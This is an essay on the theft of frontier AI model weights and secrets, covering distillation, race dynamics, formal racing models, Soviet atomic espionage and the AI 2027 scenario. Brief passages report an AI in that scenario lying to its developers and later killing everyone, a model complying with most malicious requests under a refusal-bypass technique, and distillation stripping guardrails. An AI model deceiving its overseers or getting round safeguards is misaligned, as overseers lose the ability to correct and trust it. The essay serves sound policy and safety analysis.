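How harm grows with the number of months depends on how the model is misused. A ransomware gang might earn roughly twice as much in six months as in three. A group that needs advice on one difficult step in making a weapon might get it in a week, so even a theft in month 6 could be disastrous. If a group needs nine months to prepare an attack, it could start with the stolen model and finish with the open one. The theft would then make the attack happen sooner, but it would not be the only thing that made the attack possible.

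Published gaps also understate how long a thief could have a capability that nobody can download, because they generally start when the closed model is released. If the developer in the example tests its model for two months before releasing it, the published gap is five months, but someone who steals the model on the day it is finished has it for seven months before anyone can download a model that matches it. If the developer never releases the model, it may not appear in the published figures.

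Unreleased models are therefore the most dangerous to have stolen. Theft may be the only way to get one, so a thief gains much more than freedom from refusals. The developer may have held the model back because of what it can do, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview. The companies and agencies that would have to defend against its abilities may not know about them. Banerjee also sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, though the harm then would come through racing.

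The case for strong security to prevent misuse is strongest when the model is unreleased and the potential thief is a hostile state, which may be able to steal the weights, run many copies and use them itself. It is weakest for a model that has been on sale for six months, because an open-weight model may already be about as good.

### Distillation as a rival route

A company can get some of the benefit of a rival's model without stealing it. In *distillation*, a developer asks a strong model questions and trains another model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a model from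 the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then train on it as often as they like.

In September 2026 three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* lists the six companies named in their advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, these companies had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, and distillation was "the core" of their development strategy. The agencies alleged that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. They thought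 that political leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

US officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that a US official told Reuters the Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. According to the official, they said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. The defence has some force, since distillation is not itself illegal and AI developers in many countries use it. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, and the agencies' complaint concerned companies that allegedly disguised where their requests came from.

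People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM 5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

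The answer matters for theft, because Z.ai and Moonshot make the open-weight models that did best in several of these measurements. If the US official is right, stopping distillation would slow the two companies' progress and lengthen the gap, so a stolen model would give more months of extra access. If the people close to the Chinese developers are right, the gap would stay short anyway. Raschka's figures fit either account. Amazon, which the advisory doesn't accuse of distillation, is 84 days further behind than Moonshot, but the two companies also differ in many other ways.

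Distillation transfers much less than theft does. It can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that is cheaper to run, AsiaOne reports, but it can't reproduce everything the teacher can do, and the student's developer still needs advanced chips. The student learns only from the answers its developer collects. If the teacher's safeguards work, few of those answers will explain how to make a pathogen. A thief isn't limited to those answers and can also take an unreleased model. But the student may not keep the teacher's safeguards. The US government warned that distillation can strip away the guardrails on a model's answers, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

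Protecting the weights, even to SL5, does not stop distillation, because rivals can improve their own models using answers from the service that the developer sells. Their requests are also hard to pick out among ordinary ones. Rescorla cites Anthropic's count of more than 3 million exchanges with Moonshot and compares it with the 2 billion queries a day that OpenAI reportedly handled in 2025. All of Moonshot's exchanges together would be about 0.15 percent of one day's traffic on a service of that size.

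### Defending society instead

Some security experts think it is a mistake to rely on containing models at all. Rescorla argues that it is impractical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing AI. Capable open-weight models are already in circulation and cannot be recalled, and each new one gives attackers more to work with. At best, containment forces attackers to supply their own chips and accept results "slightly behind" those of the leading models. Governments are doing little to change this. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models for cyber risk reportedly excludes open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

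On this view, governments should focus on defences that work no matter which model an attacker has. Rescorla recommends controls on the ingredients for chemical and biological weapons, checks on orders for dangerous biological material, and ordinary police and intelligence work. The priorities against hacking are software in hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and widely used open-source code that few people pay for. AI might make it easy to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common kinds of flaw. Programmers used Anthropic's Fable to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in under two weeks, although it isn't yet clear that such rewrites make software safer.

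In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor resilience over nonproliferation. They think that restrictions on who may hold powerful models are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. Their reasoning implies that a policy is fragile if one theft can undo it.

Open-weight models can also strengthen those defences. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the risk-management group SaferAI calls this overstated and, The Next Web reports, thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

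The best reply to Rescorla is that these defences take time to build, and delay provides that time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. The makers of Firefox had early access to Mythos, which found 271 security flaws in the browser. Rescorla mentions this early access when arguing that most software makers will not be able to fix their flaws before attackers find them. That is a good reason to give more of them a head start, which is possible only while attackers do not have the model.

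The value of a delay depends on the threat. A browser maker can fix hundreds of flaws in a few months, but the fixes must also reach users quickly, because a model can build attacks from fixes that haven't shipped, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox. Governments need much longer to set up checks on every company that makes biological material to order, so six months would help only if they had already started. Still, a stable gap gives defenders some time to prepare for each new model. A thief who takes a model before its release may eliminate that time, and if the developer doesn't notice the theft, defenders won't know they have lost that time.

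## How theft could shorten a lead and hurry development

A stolen model can raise risk even if the thief never attacks anyone with it. Suppose a developer is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend six of those months testing its next model and fixing the problems it finds. The rival then steals the current model and is only two months behind. The developer can no longer spend six months on testing and fixes without losing its lead, so it may cut them to one month.

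For theft to raise risk in this way, the lead must give the developer time for safety work, and the theft must shorten it. The developer must learn of the theft, or at least fear it, and must respond by moving faster. The time it gives up must also be time it would have spent on safety, which is a matter of degree:

safety time lost = share of the lead spent on safety × months of lead lost

If theft shortens a developer's lead by ten months, a developer that spends half its lead on safety loses five months of safety work, while one that spends a twentieth loses about two weeks.

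In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and to use it in safety research, before a more capable one replaces it. Many safety methods also only detect that a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that has no time to pause. Some people reply that safety research needs more capable models, so slower development would slow it too. But that is also a reason to spend longer with each capable model before building the next, which is easier for a developer with a lead.

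### National advantage and room for caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at all mental work, to bring a decisive military advantage, and he wants the United States to have AGI before China does. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because China could immediately use it to build better models and the American lead would vanish. He expects the Chinese government would then skip precautions, and thinks the US would have to hurry as well. He thinks a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, such as six extra months of research at the critical moment, while a lead of one to two months leaves none.

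Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts less weight on which country leads. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, he distinguishes cautious developers, who take seriously the risk that AI will pursue aims of its own, from incautious ones, who mainly want the gains. Cautious developers who are ahead can take their time, unless incautious ones can steal a model and rush to use it. He also warns that people are overconfident about which countries and companies are the good ones, and that wanting to beat the bad ones can distract from the danger that everyone builds AI carelessly.

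Aschenbrenner's argument gives little reason to worry about one American company stealing from another, but Karnofsky's gives a reason if the thief is less careful than the victim. Karnofsky's argument also applies even if the victim doesn't react to the theft, because an incautious thief could cause a disaster with the stolen model on its own. Ladish and Heim had already combined the two effects in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, arguing that better security would ease competitive pressure on AGI developers and make it harder for careless groups to build AGI.

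Some evidence suggests that the most likely thieves would be less careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing refusals, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings are indirect evidence of how a company would handle a model that could do AI research, and Anthropic competes with these developers and wants tighter limits on China's access to chips.

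### Stolen weights close the gap once

Stealing a model's weights lets a thief catch up only to that model. Whether the thief then falls behind again depends on talent and *compute*, the computing power available for training and running models. If the leader makes twelve months of progress in the next year and the thief makes six, the thief ends the year six months behind.

The United States currently has an advantage in compute. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimated that tighter export controls would leave the US with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The Huawei comparison understates what Chinese developers have, because they also get American chips, some through loopholes in the controls. Aschenbrenner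 thought in 2024 that China might outbuild the US because it could construct enormous data centres more easily. The chip figures are evidence against this so far, because data centres need chips.

A stolen model that can do AI research would have a more lasting effect. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* points out that such a model could help a rival build its successors or produce training data for them. The rival would still be short of chips. Anthropic argues that finding better methods takes a lot of compute, because researchers test their ideas by training models. A thief with an eleventh of the leader's compute could run roughly an eleventh as many automated researchers and experiments. That might be a huge improvement on its human staff, but the thief probably couldn't keep up with a leader using the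 same model.

Delaying a theft can be nearly as good as preventing it for competition between developers, Karnofsky says in an interview included in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). If better defences delay a state's theft by several months, he says, the developer may have a better model by the time the theft succeeds.

### Stolen insights make later training cheaper

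What a rival would save by stealing insights depends on how fast training methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that among language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Over a year, that is a reduction by a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

A training run that cost $1 billion at the start of a year would therefore cost about $350 million at the end of it on the same chips. A rival whose methods are a year out of date has to pay the full $1 billion. If it steals the year's insights, it can pay about $350 million instead, and it saves again on its next run. Or it can still spend $1 billion and get the equivalent of 2.8 times as much compute.

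The benefit of a theft shrinks over time, because the rival would eventually have discovered many of the methods itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. The leader also keeps inventing, so what a rival steals once goes out of date. A spy who stays in place for years is therefore much more useful than a single theft. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumes that China already gets "nightly downloads" of American AI research, but he offers no evidence.

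The eight-month figure is now old, and newer estimates of how fast the required compute falls vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) says it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Anson Ho, who led the study behind the eight-month figure, gave a best guess of about 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. He put an 80 percent chance on the factor being between 2 and 50, and said his answer might change from day to day. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also has a median of around 10, from estimates between 2 and 400, but describes its method as quite unreliable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3 from the falling cost of running open models.

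The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which arrives at 16× to 60× a year by tracking the cheapest model yet to reach each level of ability. This is close to the position of a follower, who only has to match what someone else has done. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6× a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

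How much a thief would gain depends heavily on which estimate is used. The last column of the table shows how many years behind in methods a rival would have to be for stolen insights to offset having an eleventh of the leader's compute. This number is log(11) divided by the log of the yearly factor.

| Yearly factor | Source | Cost of a $1 billion run after a year | Gap in methods worth 11 times the compute |
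|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | $625 million | About 5 years |
| 2.8 | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | $350 million | 2 years 4 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI | $100 million | 1 year |
| 60 | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (upper end) | $17 million | 7 months |

Aschenbrenner claims that obtaining American secrets could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute to China. He assumes that each year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.2, so a tenfold gain represents two years of progress and a hundredfold gain four. He expected American companies to be years ahead by default if they could keep their secrets. But Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months", and six months of progress at Aschenbrenner's rate is worth a factor of only 1.8. At Ho's faster rate it is worth about 3.2, which would help China but fall far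 short of offsetting an elevenfold disadvantage in chips.

Chinese companies may also trail American ones by less in methods than in models. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, DeepSeek matched leading American models on several tests with roughly a tenth of the compute, partly through its own innovations. If Chinese companies trail mainly because they lack chips, they have less to learn from American secrets than the gap in models suggests.

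A thief with few chips may also gain less from the same idea than a developer with many. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to Epoch AI's account of the paper, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in a very small run and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. The experiments were tiny by industry standards, so applying the results to real models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

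Ho thinks that much of the remaining gain comes from better training data, which is harder to pass on in conversation than an idea. Researchers published both of the big changes, so the historical rate mostly measures progress that everyone could read about and is a rough guide to the value of secrets. Leading companies now publish much less, and what they keep to themselves could be worth considerably more or less than that rate suggests.

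### Whether the leader would have been careful

The leading companies' closest rivals are often each other. On the index of general ability in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. OpenAI could hardly have spent a year on safety without losing first place to Anthropic, even if China had stolen nothing. An American lead over China therefore gives the American companies much time for caution only if they slow down together, by agreement or because a law requires it. Otherwise, they are likely to use that time to work on products.

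Some leading AI companies say they want to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks worse. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. He also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's training in that essay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). This is only modest evidence that a leading company will give up some time for caution, because a company that wants credit for restraint has reason to publicise it.

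America's lead over China may be too short to make AI development safe, even without theft. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the lead is "nowhere near that long". He wants a pause followed by an international agreement. But if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US develop AI as slowly as it could without losing. Under that plan, any theft that shortened the lead would reduce the time available for safety by the same amount.

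The leader's response also depends on whether it believes a theft has happened. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep the theft secret, and a developer that doesn't know about the theft won't hurry because of it. A company that shares Andreessen's assumption, however, may rush even though nobody has stolen anything. Better security would reduce the pressure to hurry only if the leader trusted it, and a company can't easily confirm that it has no spies.

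A leader that does discover a theft has other choices. It could tighten its security, ask its government to retaliate, or negotiate with the thief. A leader that expects its next model to be stolen too also has a reason to delay building it.

### Whether likely theft makes racing pointless

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take that reasoning further and argue that the likelihood of theft makes racing less attractive. They criticise the view that a country should hurry to build AGI because the winner could dominate everyone else. They argue that domination probably requires a large lead, since a rival with slightly weaker AI could still defend itself. But if capable states can steal leading models, a rival with the skill to use and improve them can keep catching up. A country that raced would then take on all the dangers of hurried development and might still never dominate its rivals.

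The paper uses scores to represent how good each outcome is for a country. Only their order is meant to matter.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

Under the original scores, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a two-sided race because of its dangers. They also lower the score for racing alone, partly because rivals might steal the leader's technology and partly because they might sabotage or bomb its data centres. Under the revised scores, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

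But a country also loses nothing by racing. On the revised scores, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and beats it by 1 to 0 if the rival races, so a country that is unsure of its rival should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. That may well be true, but it is a claim about diplomacy, and the likelihood of theft does little to support it. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

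They also accept that AI may improve defences enough to prevent theft, which would make a lead easier to keep and racing more attractive. AI that does AI research could also carry the leader far ahead before anyone could steal its models. They reply that such rapid progress would make humans more likely to lose control, so the leader might not get to use its advantage.

The argument also holds only if the people in charge believe it. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is likely under present conditions, but he concludes that the US should secure its laboratories and stay ahead. Companies race for customers as well as strategic power, and a secret theft by a foreign government wouldn't take many customers away.

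### What atomic espionage suggests

Aschenbrenner's historical example is a case where secrecy worked. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then made a faulty measurement and ruled graphite out, so the German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the project. The historian Mark Walker thinks the error mattered less, because German officials knew that purer graphite might work but thought it would cost too much.

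Soviet atomic espionage is a better test of how theft affects a lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, and several other spies passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. By these estimates, theft saved the Soviet Union between one and a half and three years. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted six or seven years instead of four.

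The designs were of little use without uranium, much as stolen insights are of little use without chips. Soviet teams found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, later said the uranium had saved about a year. Soviet scientists repeated many of the American measurements in case the spies had passed on false information, so the spying saved less time than it might have.

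The American response fits the argument only in part. The first public evidence of the spying came in early 1946, after a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa defected with documents. This evidence made Congress keener on secrecy, and the Atomic Energy Act of that year stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The Soviet test did much more than the spying evidence to hurry American weapons work. It set off a debate about the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and on 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered its development to go ahead, against the advice of the government's senior scientific advisers. News that British police had arrested Fuchs two days later added to the alarm, and in March Truman approved a larger programme.

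The United States therefore sped up mainly because it saw what its rival could do. An AI developer might likewise do little about a suspected theft until a rival released a model as good as its own.

The caution the United States gave up is harder to identify. In 1946, while it still had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet government refused because it already had its own bomb project and didn't want to negotiate while behind. This precedent offers little support for Anthropic's view that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the US is far ahead.

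AI theft looks worse than atomic espionage in some ways. Stolen weights are ready to run, while the Soviet Union had to spend years building reactors and factories to use the designs Fuchs supplied. Espionage also saved the Soviets less time than the American monopoly lasted, but one theft of weights could wipe out an AI lead of a few months. And a stolen model might help design its successor, which a bomb can't do.

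## What formal models, scenarios and simulation games show

The claim that theft speeds up development depends on how the leader reacts when its lead shrinks. There are few historical cases to test this against, so researchers have studied the reaction with mathematical models, written scenarios and role-playing games.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

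score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' *enmity*. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A winner with safety s can therefore expect a payoff of s, and each loser can expect (1 − e)s.

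Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. That would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s for losing. It is content to lose if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so it chooses

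s = min(1, Δ/e)

which is the result that Armstrong and his co-authors give.

The model does not include theft, but the effect of a theft can reasonably be inferred by treating it as a cut in the leader's lead, Δ. With an enmity (e) of 0.5 and a lead of 0.6, Δ/e is 1.2, so the leader can choose complete safety and still win, and the risk of disaster is zero. If theft cuts the lead to 0.2, Δ/e falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent. If the leader kept its safety at 1 after the theft, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8, which would be much better for it than the payoff of 0.5 it would get by losing.

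The same theft does very different amounts of damage depending on how much the teams mind losing to each other:

| Enmity | Disaster risk with a lead of 0.6 | Disaster risk with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 67% |
| 1 | 40% | 80% |

In the model, theft is harmless if the remaining lead is still at least as large as the enmity. It does the most damage when the original lead is only just large enough for complete safety. With an enmity of 1, the race is already dangerous before any theft.

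Reducing enmity could therefore offset a theft. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same formula to study a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge makes losing less painful, which lowers the effective enmity. In the example above, if all the firms valued the donations as highly as their own profits, a pledge of 60 percent would lower the enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 and restore complete safety after the theft. But few firms are likely to value donations that highly, and the winner would have to keep its promise.

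The exact percentages shouldn't be taken as predictions, because teams in the model choose their level of safety only once and know precisely how much risk they are taking. The model also implies that two exactly level teams with any enmity between them would take no precautions and would be certain to cause a disaster. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that it delayed some training in 2026 while it was almost level with OpenAI.

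### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Armstrong and his co-authors also compared what happens when teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give the following average risks for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
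|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when no team knows its own position in the race or its rivals' positions. A team then can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, but it knows that the cut would make its own victory more dangerous. If a team learns that it is close behind, it has a good reason to risk cutting safety to get ahead, and the leader has to respond.

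Risk usually rises further when teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, but not always. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take big risks and strong ones feel fairly secure. If skill matters little, most teams are weak enough to take those risks, and revealing every team's capability can then be safer. When enmity between teams is low, even a modest lead lets the leader be somewhat cautious, provided everyone can see it.

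This matters when a spy reports how well an unreleased model performs but does not steal its weights or the methods behind it. The report would change what the teams know but not the size of the lead. If the teams went from knowing only their own capability to knowing everyone's, the average risk would rise from 33 to 42 percent in one column of the table and fall from 78 to 67 percent in the other. Keeping test results and release plans secret could therefore reduce danger in some races, even if leaks would teach a rival nothing about how to train models.

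The effect of spying also depends on what the spy finds. News of a close race encourages both sides to hurry, but a leader who learns that the runner-up is far behind can relax. The model also assumes that all teams learn how close the race is at the same time, whereas a spy usually informs only one side.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case in which teams know nothing, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now that public tests rank the leading models, although companies can still hide what their unreleased models can do.

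Theft could also bring a new team into the race. When all teams know each other's capabilities, a newcomer that ranks third changes nothing, because only the gap between the top two matters. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where e is enmity. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams would be completely safe, but adding a third would reduce every team's safety level to two thirds and raise the risk to 33 percent.

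### Hidden progress and agreed pacing

A newer model leads to almost the opposite conclusion about information. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. Once one firm's capability does, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment.

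The firms care only about profits, but they may still slow down to protect them. Whether they do depends on the *effective hazard*, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the point where safety research has kept up. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. The results are then:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
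|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint restraint |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

Pacing here means that once a firm's capability has caught up with safety research, the firm advances no faster than that research. In the middle range, both firms would generally be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too.

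In this model, two evenly matched firms can hold back from racing indefinitely, whereas in the older one a tie is the most dangerous position. The difference arises because the firms can watch each other, and each expects its rival to respond to cheating by racing. A theft that wiped out a lead would therefore not necessarily cause a disaster.

Hidden progress weakens that threat. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's internal models become visible only when it deploys them, after a delay L. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. If safety research moves at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. Whatever the delay, an agreement to pace cannot last when the danger is low and can last when it is high enough. In between, it lasts only if the delay is short enough.

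Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR, a group that assesses advanced models. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' progress is dangerous because the teams in their model can use it only to decide when to take risks. Firms that have agreed to slow down can also use it to detect cheating. Spying on progress therefore looks harmful in an uncontrolled race but potentially useful under an agreement, though an evaluator could provide the same information without a security breach.

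This model doesn't include theft either. It assumes that a firm that cheats keeps its lead, so a firm would gain less by cheating if a rival could steal what it built in secret. But a thief that could hide the stolen AI model would have a new way to cheat. The formal model doesn't determine which effect would be larger.

### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known scenario of AI theft is AI 2027, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, in mid-2026. China's intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will tighten its security afterwards. They therefore have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one.

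In the scenario "AI 2027", Chinese spies wait until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model built by the US company OpenBrain that can triple the pace of research into better training methods. OpenBrain notices an unusual transfer and tells the White House. The government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, a Chinese AI company, but these do little damage. Russia has also been stealing research secrets, but it has no serious AI project in which to use them.

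Later in 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest AI has been lying to them. They have to decide whether to continue while China is only a few months behind. AI 2027's summary lists the theft as one factor that worsens competitive pressure, because it shortens the American lead. In one ending, the company continues and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and humanity survives, although a small committee ends up with enormous power. Because the theft happens in both endings, it makes caution harder in this scenario but not impossible.

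*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the co-authors, explains the security assumptions. It adapts RAND's five levels into separate scales for weights and secrets. To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching category of attacker from stealing them within two months. For secrets, it must have the same chance of keeping an attacker from getting a tenth of the most useful 10 kilobytes of information from the past month.

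Dean expects secrets to be harder to protect than weights, partly because a thief needs only about one kilobyte of secrets, compared with two terabytes of weights. Dean puts the difference at about a million times, but two terabytes is about two billion times one kilobyte.

The forecast for the leading American company was:

| Date | Level for weights | Level for secrets | Employees with broad access to secrets | Employees leaking them to China |
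|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

Dean took the starting rate of leakers, 0.5 percent, from the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. The rapid improvement in 2027 depends on government help and on AI doing so much of the research that the company can cut most people's access. If AI doesn't take over the research that quickly, staff will need to keep their access, and the forecast for secrets will be much too optimistic.

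Some of the estimates draw on anonymous polls at two workshops on AI security. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. In the second poll, in January 2025, about ten people gave an average 51 percent chance that a group of 200 top researchers on a US government project would include a foreign spy or someone acting under coercion, even if the government had tried to avoid it. For an equivalent Chinese project, the average was 32 percent.

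These are the opinions of a few people who chose to attend workshops on the subject, and they probably worry about theft more than most security professionals. Dean also adjusted some of the answers to fit the story. The second group gave a 47 percent chance that the US government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month, which made the scene in which OpenBrain raises the alarm slightly less likely than not. Dean raised this estimate because the government in the scenario is paying closer attention.

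Critics have objected that China would probably steal more than one model, or get much of the benefit through distillation. One of the scenario's authors replied that a second theft was very plausible and that leaving it out had been a toss-up. In the story, OpenBrain protects its later models partly by limiting how much data can leave its data centres. That defence looks weaker if thieves can compress the weights.

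The theft may also be worth less than the scenario assumes, because its value depends on how much the stolen model speeds up research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has since conceded that its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 was too high. It thinks the speed-up had reached about that level by late 2025, but admits that the measurements are poor.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a January 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, again depicts Chinese spies inside the leading American companies and the theft of Agent-2. This shows that the group still expects theft, but it is not independent support for the prediction.

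### How the forecast for 2026 turned out

By early December 2026, it is possible to check part of the forecast:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| The leading American company's weights reach level three by the end of the year | Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3 |
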